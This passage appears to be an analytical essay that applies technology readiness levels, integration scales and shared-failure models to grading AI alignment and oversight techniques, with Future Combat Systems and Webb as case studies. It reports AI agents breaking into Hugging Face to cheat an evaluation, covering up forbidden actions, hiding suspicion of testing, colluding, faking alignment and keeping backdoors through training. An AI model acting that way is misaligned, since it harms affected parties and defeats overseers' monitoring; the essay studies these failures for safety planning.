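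El-Khoury and Kenley also found that a technology that moved quickly through one early level tended to move quickly through the next. The time from level 2 to 3 had a correlation of 0.91 with the time from 3 to 4, but neither correlated much with the time from 6 to 7 (0.04 and 0.11). This may be because researchers usually hand a technology over to the builders of an operational system at around level 6. If alignment research follows the same pattern, rapid progress in the laboratory is poor evidence of how long the later stages will take.

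### How much the levels explain

In *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change* (2011), the risk analyst Edmund Conrow re-examined the same 28 NASA programmes and disputed the results. According to El-Khoury and Kenley, his regression of schedule change on readiness had an R² of 0.26. Earlier he had repeated the calculations of Dubos and colleagues, adjusting for the small number of data points, and obtained values of 0.52 and 0.02. A fit to averages can look almost perfect even when the readiness level explains only a modest part of any single programme's schedule change, because averaging removes most of the differences between programmes at the same level.

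Conrow also objected to doing arithmetic with the levels. The numbers only rank the levels, as the letters A to I could, so an average of 4.62 has no clear meaning. He asked experts to compare the maturity of each pair of levels and used their answers to put the levels on a new scale. On that scale, the step from 4 to 5 is about 0.7 and the step from 8 to 9 is about 2.6. El-Khoury and Kenley doubted that this solved the problem, because maturity combines several things, such as the risks of delay and overspending, and no single number can measure them all.

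Another study contradicts GAO on cost. *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost* (Katz, Sarkani, Conrow and colleagues, 2015) found that during engineering and manufacturing development, the phase before full production, a weapon system's technology maturity was related to changes in schedule but not in cost. Design maturity, measured by the share of engineering drawings ready for release, was related to both. A plausible reason for the difference is that designers have to work out how the parts fit together before they can finish the drawings, and a list of separate readiness levels does not show whether they have done so.

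*Application of System Maturity Level to Cost and Schedule Risk* (Walan, 2018) did find a link with cost after combining the technologies' readiness levels into a measure for the whole system. The studies may therefore disagree partly because of how they summarise many components in one number.

Ritschel and colleagues found mixed results at an earlier stage, in research programmes at Air Force laboratories. Programmes that had reached level 6 or higher were less likely to run late, but those at level 6 or 7 were more likely to have cost growth above the average of 68%. They suggest that costs may grow because laboratories put more money into a technology once it looks promising, and because demonstrations bring unexpected problems. The evidence is thin, since only 43 of the original 165 programmes had usable data and only five of those were at level 6 or 7. Seven of the 12 relationships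 with readiness that first appeared significant failed a further check.

Together, these studies support a link between immature technology and delay. The link with cost is less certain, and may depend on the stage of the work and on what programme managers do when a technology starts to succeed. None of the studies was an experiment, and several used overlapping data. For an alignment agenda with a deadline, delay probably matters more than cost.

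The DoD still often starts weapon programmes with immature technologies. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) examines a fast route for programmes that should deliver something within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered it with immature technologies (level 6 or lower), some of them at level 3 or 4. Seven of eight programmes currently on the route still have immature technologies. The F-15EX fighter, whose critical technologies were at level 7 or higher at the start, reached full-rate production within five years. The programme to replace the B-52 bomber's engines now expects to take 14 years to deliver a first capability.

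Eleven programmes had started without listing their critical technologies. One, the XM30 infantry vehicle, listed its critical technologies only this year, seven years after it joined the fast route, and the Army then found that several were immature. An alignment agenda can have the same fault if it describes a promising method without naming the components the method depends on.

### Readiness scales for AI

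Several groups have adapted the levels to AI, because a model that works in one setting may fail in another for reasons a hardware test would not reveal. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) note that a military AI model could reach level 7, with a prototype working in real conditions, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They would also require a minimum standard in five areas: alignment, justified confidence (trust that rests on test results), governance, data and user readiness. For alignment, they suggest passing a system if extensive tests find no violation of set limits. They accept that complete assurance is arguably impossible and that how much alignment is enough is partly a value judgement.

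Lavin and colleagues designed a scale for machine learning in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021). Reviewers must approve each move to a higher level, and a project can return to an earlier one. A system takes the level of its least mature part. That rule suits a plan that needs every part to work, but it is too strict for a plan with redundant safeguards, where one mature safeguard might be enough. El-Khoury and Kenley also thought the minimum might be better than an average, but they recommended looking at how the parts depend on one another.

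Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, merged this scale with two others. They group the levels by where the evidence comes from:

- Levels 1 to 4 cover theory and laboratory work, including tests on public benchmarks.
- Levels 5 and 6 require a relevant environment, with real data that represent the intended use.
- Levels 7 to 9 require the operational environment, beginning with a pilot or a trial on live data. Level 9 also requires sustained use, with checks for declining performance and a process for responding to it.

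A technology's readiness level also depends on how broad its developer's claim is. Evidence that a monitor catches cheating on programming tasks may justify a high level for that job, but only a low level for the claim that it catches every kind of misbehaviour. Much of the disagreement about the maturity of alignment research comes from confusing narrow claims with broad ones.

### Grading alignment techniques

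Each technique below therefore gets two rough grades, one for use on today's models and one for overseeing systems whose work people cannot check.

| Technique | Today's models | Systems people cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 9 | 3 |
| Self-assessment for misuse | 8 | 2–3 |
| Reading a model's written reasoning | 7 | 3–4 |
| Translating internal activity into text | 7 | 4 |
| Weak-to-strong training | 4 | 3–4 |

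RLHF is at level 9 for making chatbots follow ordinary requests, because developers have used it on widely deployed models for years. A level 9 technique can still have faults, and models trained with RLHF can learn to flatter their users. The evidence on how RLHF performs for work that human raters cannot judge comes from laboratory substitutes, such as the weak-to-strong experiments by Burns and colleagues, which gave poor results on reward modelling.

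Self-assessment is a newer technique with good evidence from production. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking Claude to report whether the user's request may be harmful, what kind of harm is involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

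Anthropic has used the method since June, and it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. With Claude Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another AI classifier, so they do not show what share of all misuse the method catches. The method also mainly detects harmful requests from users. If the model were trying to deceive its developers, it would be writing the report on its own conduct, so success at catching misuse by users is little evidence that the method would catch this deception.

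Reading a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is already a practical way to find out what the model is trying to do, but it may become less useful as models improve. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The *Technical primer* (2 December 2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that many monitoring techniques are new, that their limits are poorly understood and that some of the most useful could degrade.

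An aircraft part normally keeps its readiness level while its design and use stay the same. But an unchanged monitor can lose its level when the developer releases a new model, so its level should always be listed with the model it was tested on.

Interpretability is too broad to have a single grade. Its most ambitious aim, a full account of the mechanisms inside a model, is still at about level 3. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's team described moving away from that aim to work on more immediate problems. Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's team, says it made a similar change after a complete explanation proved difficult, and that it now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

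Translating a model's internal activity into text has progressed much faster. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The first turns a pattern of internal activity into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the pattern from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the original pattern. But nothing in the training directly requires the description to be a faithful explanation, so the team checked its findings with other methods.

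In May 2026 the team reported using the technique to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, which revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. By December, according to Lindsey, Anthropic was running monitors based on such tools in production, although the team did not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That supports a 7 for finding problems in current models. An 8 would require systematic tests across all the conditions in which the monitors have to work.

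Simpler tools, such as probes, can also read a model's internal activity. Probes are small classifiers that detect a particular signal inside a model. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability software, reports finding a signal that accompanies reward hacking, where a model gets its reward by cheating instead of doing the task. Its probes can detect this signal in real time. Detecting reward hacking is a narrower job than finding any hidden aim, and probably easier to bring to a high readiness level.

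Weak-to-strong training has the lowest grade for present use because the Claude team's gains on small models disappeared in production. A technique that does well at level 4 but fails in more realistic conditions stays at level 4. Debate is at a similar stage.

Under the rule that a system takes the level of its least mature part, a plan for very capable AI that needed all five techniques would be at level 2 or 3. The NASA table doesn't provide an expected delay for such a plan, because it starts at level 4 and covers spacecraft, but a schedule that assumes no delay would still be hard to defend.

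### Testing without the real environment

None of the grades in the last column is higher than 4, because level 5 requires testing in a relevant environment. For these techniques, that would mean testing on a system whose work its overseers cannot check and which might have reasons to mislead them. Today's models already do some work that is hard to check, but it is difficult to turn that work into a test. To score an oversight method, researchers need to know which of the model's answers were right or which of its actions were harmful, and they can only know this if someone is able to check the work.

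Researchers imitate the situation in which a system knows more than its supervisor. One way to do this is to handicap the overseer while the experimenters have the correct answers, as in the weak-to-strong experiments and many debate experiments. These tests show whether a method can get good work out of the stronger system, but in most of them that system has no aim of its own to protect.

A second method is to plant a fault in a model and have auditors look for it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with access to the text descriptions did better than those using other methods, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had produced the fault. This test is closer to the real problem, because the auditors do not know what they are looking for. But a fault that arose by itself might leave different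 traces from a planted one, and a much more capable model might hide it better.

Space engineers face a milder version of this difficulty. GAO accepts level 6 as mature for satellites because it is hard to test a technology in space before launch. This allowance works because engineers have measured the vacuum, temperatures and radiation a satellite will meet, and can reproduce them on the ground. The same allowance is harder to justify for alignment techniques, because nobody has a comparable list of conditions for AI systems beyond human supervision. Burns and colleagues started one by naming two ways their experiments may have been too easy, but nobody knows how many other differences matter.

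Unlike a satellite part in a test chamber, a model can also notice that the test is an imitation, and it might behave better as a result. This is a practical problem, since the audit found that Claude Opus 4.6 had unspoken suspicions of being tested. Reading what a model writes may therefore not be enough to detect the problem. Techniques that read internal activity could help make other safety tests more trustworthy, if those techniques remain reliable themselves.

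Real incidents happen in the operational environment and nobody planted the faults, so they supply some evidence that imitations cannot. Lindsey mentions AI systems that attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and describes using interpretability to investigate the causes. Goodfire describes an incident in July in which hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how to cheat on an evaluation. However, investigators can study only the incidents that somebody noticed, so a method that explains those well might still miss the ones that matter most.

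Google DeepMind's plan assumes approximate continuity. If that holds, the problem would be easier, because developers could use the current model as a rough test environment for the next one. They would have to repeat the tests with every model, and the fact that models now write down less suggests that even a single generation can change what a monitor can detect.

Safety research can move quickly when the relevant environment is available. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. The method had to match the combined results of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. The company was only moderately confident of success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished on 6 October, almost three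 months early, which is a slip of about −28% by the formula used for the NASA programmes. This was one goal, and the company judged the result itself. But it could test the method on its own working classifiers and compare it with real human attackers. Neither is possible for a technique meant to supervise systems that nobody can yet check.

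## Why components that work alone fail when joined

Readiness levels grade components one at a time. A monitor, a model that reviews its alarms and a switch that stops an AI agent could each reach level 9 separately but fail together if the reviewing model misreads the alarms or gets them too late. Engineers have also tried to grade the connections between components, with limited success, so much of what they know about integration comes from the histories of particular projects.

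### What users of the levels find missing

Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar (2015), in *Technology Readiness Levels at 40*, interviewed people who work with readiness levels at seven organisations, including NASA, BP, John Deere and Google. They identified 15 recurring difficulties. One was integration, because engineers design components to suit their neighbours, so changing one component may mean changing others. Another was that readiness levels do not cover the interface between two components. A technology manager at BP blamed poor interface management for many of the big mistakes seen in 18 years in the industry. A consultant in oil and gas reported that assessors usually grade each component without regard to its interfaces, and that two pieces of equipment often need several rounds of changes before they fit.

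NASA's handbook partly allows for this by lowering a proven unit's technology readiness level from 9 to 5 when engineers put it into a different configuration. Practice is less settled, and one person at NASA was still asking whether a whole vehicle loses its level 9 when someone replaces a single part with a less mature one.

*Technology readiness levels* (Olechowski, Eppinger and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up study, used 19 interviews and a survey to rank the 15 difficulties. Practitioners considered those related to system complexity, including integration and interfaces, the most critical. This ranking of opinions shows what experienced engineers worry about, but not how much delay or cost integration causes.

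### Grading the connections

Sauser, Forbes and colleagues (2009), in *Defining an Integration Readiness Level for Defense Acquisition*, describe a nine-step scale for the connection between two components.

| Integration level | What engineers have established |
|---|---|
| 1 | The medium that will connect the components |
| 2 | The components can influence each other through it |
| 3 | They can exchange data that both can interpret |
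| 4 | They can check that the data received match the data sent |
| 5 | They can start, manage and end the connection |
| 6 | They can translate and structure the information for its intended use, including its units |
| 7 | The connection meets its requirements, such as speed and reliability |
| 8 | The joined components pass tests in the system's environment |
| 9 | The joined components work in actual missions |

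According to Sauser and colleagues, many failed integrations never get past level 3 because engineers assume that two technologies are fully integrated once they can exchange information. Exchanging information was not enough for NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, one of the cases used to try out the scale. In 1999 one team's software gave the effect of thruster firings in pound-force seconds. Another team's software received the numbers intact and could process them, but it read them as newton-seconds. The spacecraft flew too close to Mars, and NASA lost it.

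Sauser and colleagues report that the scale would have revealed weak integration in such cases, while older measures would have missed the causes. But they already knew how these projects had gone wrong, so this is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

AI components can reach level 3 almost immediately because language models accept nearly any text. A monitor can send another model a warning in plain English and get a sensible-looking reply. It takes more work to establish that both models use "high risk" in the same way.

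### One score for a whole system

Sauser and colleagues also combined the two scales into a system readiness level (SRL). The formula, which Ross (2016), in *Application of System and Integration Readiness Levels to Department of Defense Research*, restates and criticises, multiplies each component's technology level by the integration level of its connection. With both scales divided by 9, the score of component i is:

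SRLᵢ = (1/mᵢ) × Σⱼ (IRLᵢⱼ/9) × (TRLⱼ/9)

IRLᵢⱼ is the integration level between components i and j. The sum has mᵢ terms, one for component i itself, whose connection with itself counts as 9, and one for each component connected to it. Averaging the component scores gives a system score between 0 and 1.

Suppose a detector flags suspicious actions by an AI agent, a reviewer judges the flagged cases, and a switch halts the agent on the reviewer's command. All three components are at level 9, as is the connection between the detector and the reviewer. The connection between the reviewer and the switch is only at level 1, because engineers have chosen a medium for it but built nothing. The detector and the switch have no direct connection.

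| Component | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | (1 + 1) / 2 | 1.00 |
| Reviewer | (1 + 1 + 0.11) / 3 | 0.70 |
| Switch | (1 + 0.11) / 2 | 0.56 |
| Whole system | Average of the three | 0.75 |

This system cannot halt the agent. If every component and connection in the same design were at level 7, with prototypes working in real conditions and connections meeting their requirements, the score would be only 0.68. The useless system gets the higher average because its excellent components offset the missing connection in the score, even though a conjunctive plan fails if any part is missing.

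The formula has other problems. According to Olechowski and colleagues, Jimenez and Mavris doubted that the integration scale suits every kind of system and objected to treating the two scales as independent. The definitions support the second objection, because a connection can reach level 9 only if the components do too.

Jimenez and Mavris also objected to the averaging. The levels give an order, as Conrow pointed out about the technology scale, but not the distances between steps. A project with components at levels 3 and 9 averages 6, and one with components at 5 and 6 averages 5.5, so the first ranks higher. Renumbering the top three levels as 6.2, 6.4 and 6.6 would keep the levels in the same order but lower the first project's average to 4.8, putting it behind the second. Multiplying two such scales makes the problem worse.

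Ross proposed a version that adds manufacturing readiness and adjusts the expected levels to the stage of research. A system's score equals its average technology level when its interfaces and manufacturing have kept pace, and falls below it when they lag, which gives planners a useful warning. But the score is still an average, and without the manufacturing term the system with the missing connection would score about 6.8 out of 9.

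Rating a system at the level of its least mature part would catch the missing connection if assessors graded connections too, but it can exaggerate a small problem. An engineering manager at BP described how new valves at level 3 put an entire blowout preventer, which seals an oil well in an emergency, at level 3, even though engineers could have quickly raised the valves to level 5 by testing them in a pressure chamber. A team at John Deere tried the system readiness level (SRL) and gave up on it, and a NASA technologist said nobody had yet come up with a useful measure for whole systems.

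The most informative record of a conjunctive plan is probably a list of every component and connection, with the readiness level of each and the work it still needs. The lowest levels show where the plan would fail today, and the estimates of remaining work show which of those weak points should worry an assessor most.

### The Army's Future Combat Systems

The US Army began developing Future Combat Systems in May 2003 to replace much of its heavy equipment, including the Abrams tank. Francis (2004) described the plan to Congress for GAO in *The Army's Future Combat Systems' Features, Risks, and Alternatives*. A wireless network would link 18 new types of vehicles, drones, sensors and weapons. The Army needed 53 critical technologies, 157 complementary systems developed alongside the programme, about 100 network interfaces and an estimated 34 million lines of software.

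The Army's programme allowed five and a half years from the start of development to the decision to begin production, less time than a single major weapon usually took. About three quarters of the technologies were below level 7 at the start. Army officials admitted that the programme had not really been ready, but they wanted to create "irreversible momentum" for changing the Army's culture.

By March 2006, GAO counted 49 critical technologies. None had reached level 7, and only 18 had reached level 6. The Army also depended on 52 outside programmes, each essential for the whole to perform as intended. If each had an independent 99% chance of being ready, the chance that all were ready would be only 59%. At 95% each, it would be 7%. Several of the 52 programmes were short of money or had serious technical problems.

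The components' requirements also depended on one another. The Army wanted to send a brigade anywhere in the world within four days, so its vehicles had to fit into a C-130 transport aircraft. Each vehicle therefore had to weigh less than about 20 tons, a third of the weight of an Abrams tank. At that weight it could not carry heavy armour, so its crew would have to find and destroy the enemy before being hit. To do that, they needed the network to deliver information from drones and sensors quickly. The network needed new radios, which a separate programme, the Joint Tactical Radio System, was still developing. Even a vehicle that met its weight limit would be too dangerous to fight in if the radios did not work.

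According to Francis, an internal study found that the planned systems needed ten times the network's available bandwidth. Drone sensors were the largest users, so the Army began developing a way to transmit their data at higher frequencies, which required updated radios and new antennas. Francis warned that the network could prove unacceptable if one crucial technology failed or if several fell slightly short at once. Testing components alone can reveal an outright failure, but small shortfalls may look acceptable until engineers join the parts.

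GAO traced how one change would lead to others. If engineers relaxed the requirement for dealing with mines, the vehicles might need more armour, which would make them heavier and harder to transport. If they relaxed the requirement for guiding missiles, soldiers might have to carry more weapons, and the vehicles would be less able to destroy enemies before being hit. The Army had agreed nearly 11,500 requirements for the system as a whole and expected to write about 90,000 more for its parts, so nobody could work out all these effects in advance.

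GAO reported that by June 2009 the vehicles had grown from 19 to 29 tons and the Army had given up using the C-130 as their main transport. The software estimate had passed 114 million lines. Three months earlier, GAO had found four critical technologies still below the minimum acceptable maturity. The Army had spent about 60% of the development money without showing that the concept would work, and the most expensive work was still to come.

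### Cancellation and what survived

Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced on 6 April 2009 that he would restructure the Army's Future Combat System programme and cancel its crewed vehicles. The Defense Department formally ended the programme on 23 June. The Congressional Research Service's *Army Future Combat System (FCS) “Spin-Outs” and Ground Combat Vehicle (GCV)* (2009) explains that Gates thought the vehicles' design left serious questions unanswered and did not reflect the lessons of close combat in Iraq and Afghanistan. Roadside bombs had shown the value of armour. The cancellation was therefore partly a judgement that the Army had prepared for the wrong kind of war, which better integration alone would not have corrected.

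Estimates of the money spent vary. RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), which the Army commissioned, gives about $14 billion. IEEE Spectrum's *US Army's Future Combat Systems Program Formally Terminated* gives about $18 billion, and an article posted by CSBA, a defence think tank, gives about $19 billion. The Army also expected to pay the two lead contractors about $350 million in cancellation penalties.

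The Army hoped to give some of the more advanced parts to existing brigades. The first package included sensors, a small drone, a ground robot, a missile launcher and a kit for connecting vehicles to the network. Few of these survived:

- In September 2009 the package performed poorly and unreliably in a test with soldiers.
- In May 2010 the Defense Department cancelled the missile launcher, according to its testing office, DOT&E.
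- In February 2011 it cancelled the rest of the package apart from limited work on the robot and the network kit, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Ground Combat Vehicle (GCV)* (2011) records. It allowed the Army to buy network kits for only two brigades.

A research programme can leave useful results even if its plan fails. Here, though, the Army had designed most of the parts for a network that did not exist, and some of them did not work well alone either.

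RAND concluded that the Army's aims were largely right but that it had tried to do too much at once, with immature technology and a rushed schedule. The requirements named the new radio as the primary one, which discouraged engineers from considering alternatives that could have provided some of the same abilities. For several years, engineers on the radio and another essential network programme were not allowed to talk to their colleagues on Future Combat Systems, because their managers feared that news of technical problems would spread. By 2009 fewer than half of the required interfaces had been explored.

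GAO had often complained that the requirements kept changing. RAND found that some were also too rigid. The Army treated the C-130 limit as non-negotiable, although experts had warned against setting the vehicles' weight so close to the aircraft's maximum load. The Army's branches also wrote detailed requirements for their own equipment, which left engineers little room to accept a worse component to improve the whole system.

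Designing the parts for a common network from the start was still a good idea, and GAO praised it. Francis had suggested in 2004 that the Army develop and demonstrate the network before starting a full programme. That would have tested, with less at stake, the assumption on which nearly everything else depended.

### The James Webb Space Telescope

Webb also needed many new technologies to work together, and it succeeded. The telescope observes infrared light, so most of its instruments have to stay below about −230 °C, in the shade of a sunshield the size of a tennis court. The sunshield and the 6.5-metre mirror were too wide for any available rocket, so engineers folded them for launch. The telescope then had to unfold on its way to a point 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, beyond the reach of any repair crew.

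NASA counted 344 single points of failure in the James Webb Space Telescope, most of them in the unfolding, and all 178 release mechanisms had to open. If the 344 points were independent, each would need to be about 99.97% reliable to give a 90% chance that none failed. Webb launched on 25 December 2021, finished its main unfolding two weeks later, and produced its first science images in July 2022.

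NASA had developed the hardest parts early. By January 2007 it had brought the project's ten new technologies to level 6, more than a year before it committed to building the telescope.

The project still ran late and over budget. In 2009 NASA set a budget of about $5.0 billion and planned to launch in June 2014. The project eventually cost about $9.7 billion and launched seven and a half years late. Counting from NASA's commitment in 2008, it took more than thirteen years instead of about six, a slip of over 120%. NASA programmes that began at level 6 slipped by an average of 20%.

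An independent panel blamed the early overruns mainly on budgeting and management, because the original budget left out known work and held too little in reserve. Later problems arose while engineers were assembling and testing the spacecraft, which can be slow and expensive even when the technologies are mature. Technicians damaged thruster valves by cleaning them with the wrong solvent, and fasteners came off the sunshield's covers during a test that simulated the noise of launch.

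The delays at least gave engineers time to find such faults on the ground. They rehearsed with a partial copy of the telescope, then in 2017 put the real telescope and its instruments in a vacuum chamber, cooled them to operating temperature and tested them for about three months. They also unfolded the full-size sunshield several times and found tears in it.

No chamber was large enough to test the complete observatory in the cold with its sunshield open, so engineers combined tests of large sections and a one-third-scale sunshield with computer models. As with other spacecraft, they knew the conditions well enough to trust this combination.

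| | Future Combat Systems | Webb |
|---|---|---|
| Technology at the start of full development | About 40% of critical technologies nearing maturity | All ten new technologies at level 6 |
| Time planned | 5½ years to the production decision | About 6 years to launch |
| Outcome | Cancelled after 6 years | Launched after more than 13 years |
| Tests of the joined system | First full test planned for after the production decision | Large sections tested together before launch |
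| Main requirements | Many unsettled for years, a few too rigid | Mostly settled before construction |
| Back-up options | No planned alternative to the new radio | Duplicate electronics, and steps that controllers could pause or repeat |

Most changes to Webb's requirements came early. NASA reduced the planned mirror from 8 metres to 6.5 in the early 2000s, before it had built the parts that depended on the mirror's size. The Army, by contrast, spent years designing vehicles to fit in the C-130 before it dropped that requirement.

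We can't tell from two projects which of these differences mattered most. The Army was also building a far larger system, which had to work against enemies who would adapt to it, whereas Webb had no adversary. An alignment plan is smaller than the Army's programme, but if an AI system tried to get round its safeguards, the problem would be more like the Army's than NASA's.

### What an alignment agenda can have

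Testing the joined system is the easiest advantage to copy. Researchers can connect a detector, a reviewer and a switch today, have an agent misbehave on purpose, and measure how often the system stops it and how long this takes. They can also repeat the test thousands of times, which they couldn't do with a telescope.

Teams can test the connections between components before every component is ready. For example, a person can stand in for an unfinished AI reviewer while the team checks whether the alarms contain enough information and arrive in time. This test shows whether the connections work, but it cannot show that an AI reviewer would judge as well as the person did. None of these tests can reproduce a system far more capable than today's.

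Developers can also prepare back-ups. Google DeepMind's plan already includes containment in case training fails to produce an aligned model. For smaller failures, a developer can keep an older model available or restrict what an agent may do if its monitor stops working. Just as the Army could fall back on its existing tanks when it cancelled the new vehicles, a developer could fall back on a less capable or less convenient product, but only if the company would accept that.

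Keeping requirements fixed is harder, because developers replace their models often and each new one may behave differently. Developers can still hold constant the requirements that safety depends on, such as which records a monitor receives and how quickly the switch must act. If the monitor reads a model's written reasoning, the team training the next model should be required to keep that reasoning readable. Otherwise that team could improve the model by its own standards and unknowingly disable the monitor. Most other requirements should stay open to compromise, since the Army's experience with the C-130 shows the harm of protecting the wrong one.

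Developers can also repeat the Army's exchange of armour for information. Suppose a company limits an agent's access to its computers and also monitors what the agent does. At first, either safeguard alone might prevent serious harm. But the monitor performs well, so the company widens the agent's access to make it more useful, and safety then depends only on the monitor. The plan has changed from redundant to conjunctive, even though neither safeguard has broken and both still appear in the company's documents. To avoid this, the company could test what happens without the monitor each time it widens access, and count the safeguards as redundant only if the remaining limits would be enough on their own.

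Time is the advantage that researchers control least. The Webb telescope was just as useful to astronomers after a delay of seven and a half years. After the same delay, an alignment technique planned for 2028 would arrive in 2035 or 2036, which would be too late if developers build powerful AI by 2030. Researchers can save some time by joining rough versions of their components early, but a late agenda would be useful only if companies or governments held back the systems it was meant for.

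## When safety techniques share failures or undermine one another

Some safeguards fail under the same conditions, so when one fails, the other offers little protection. Adding one safeguard can also make another less effective. Both problems are hard to notice because each safeguard may pass every test that researchers run on it alone.

### The beta-factor model

Engineers at nuclear plants and other hazardous sites use a simple model to put a number on shared failure. In the beta-factor model, a fraction β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable all its copies at once, such as a flood or a repeated maintenance mistake. The other failures strike each component separately. If a component fails with probability q when someone needs it, the probability that all n copies fail is approximately:

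P(all fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

Suppose a pump fails on 1 in 100 occasions, and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause (β = 0.1).

| Number of pumps | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The second pump makes total failure about nine times less likely, rather than a hundred times. The third adds almost nothing, because no number of pumps can bring the chance of total failure below βq, or 1 in 1,000. The engineers would do better to keep two pumps and put them in separate buildings with separate maintenance crews. If that reduced β to 0.02, the chance that both fail would drop to about 1 in 3,400.

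In Dung and Mai's example of ten techniques, β = 0.1 would make all ten fail together about once in a hundred cases, instead of once in ten billion. A small amount of shared failure therefore removes most of the benefit of using many safeguards.

The model is crude, since a real shared cause might disable two pumps out of four. Engineers can at least estimate β from records of how similar equipment has failed. Alignment researchers have no such records, and their techniques are not identical copies. Different techniques built by different people may still share failures, and software engineers were once wrong to assume otherwise in a similar case.

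### Programs that failed together

In N-version programming, several people each write their own version of a program from the same specification, without consulting each other. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption.

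Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a thoroughly checked reference program.

Six programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, we would expect only about 127 such tests, given their individual failure rates. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

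In one pair, a Virginia program failed on 323 tests and an Irvine program failed on all of them, although less than one joint failure would be expected if the two failed independently. The Irvine program would have been useless as a backup for the Virginia program. The least reliable program, with 9,656 failures, would have been a much better backup, because it failed on only 36 of those 323 tests.

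The programmers had made the same mistakes without communicating. For example, more than one tested whether three points lay on a line by checking only for an angle of zero, forgetting that the angle could also be 180 degrees. In a preliminary analysis, about half the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or that testing tends to catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If the second explanation also holds for AI safeguards, those that survive testing may share more of their remaining weaknesses than the early prototypes did.

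However, programs that contain the same mistake do not always fail together. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases. This mistake made two or more of them fail on the same test only eight times.

The experiment used one small problem and student programmers, and a program counted as failing if any of 241 results was wrong. Two programs that failed together could therefore have given different wrong answers, which a comparison might have caught. When supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had examined only whether programs failed independently. They said they had never concluded that the method was useless, only that it might be less reliable than the theory predicted.

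Independence is also very hard to establish by testing. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 uses, independence implies a joint failure once in a million, and checking that figure would take millions of realistic tests. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very high levels of reliability, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace experiments. A safety case could not justify claiming a yearly chance of catastrophe below one in ten million by multiplying the failure rates of several monitors.

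Interest in the method has returned because language models make extra versions cheap, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). A developer could now generate ten versions of a monitor in an afternoon. But if the same model wrote all ten, they might well share more faults than the students' programs did.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai compared alignment techniques by asking which conditions could make each one fail. They chose seven techniques and seven conditions, and judged each combination by argument.

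| Condition | Techniques marked as exposed | Marked as unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not or cannot accept the cost of safety, including weaker performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalisation, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in their development | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalisation, representation engineering | None |
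| AI systems collude with one another | RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalisation, debate | Scientist AI |
| Narrow training makes a model misbehave widely (emergent misalignment) | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalisation, debate | None |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalisation, debate | None |
| Models generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | None |

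Emergent misalignment is the newest of these conditions. Researchers trained language models to write insecure code, and the models then behaved badly in many unrelated areas.

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation can all fail under the same five conditions, and the last two have identical entries in Dung and Mai's comparison. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to the usual training sequence, which all three techniques rely on. These techniques are also among the easiest to adopt. If a developer combines them, just one of the shared conditions could make all three fail.

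Researchers have already seen one joint failure of this type. Dung and Mai cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues on a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. Training on examples of good behaviour, RLHF, and adversarial training (training on inputs designed to provoke failures) could not remove the backdoor, even when used together.

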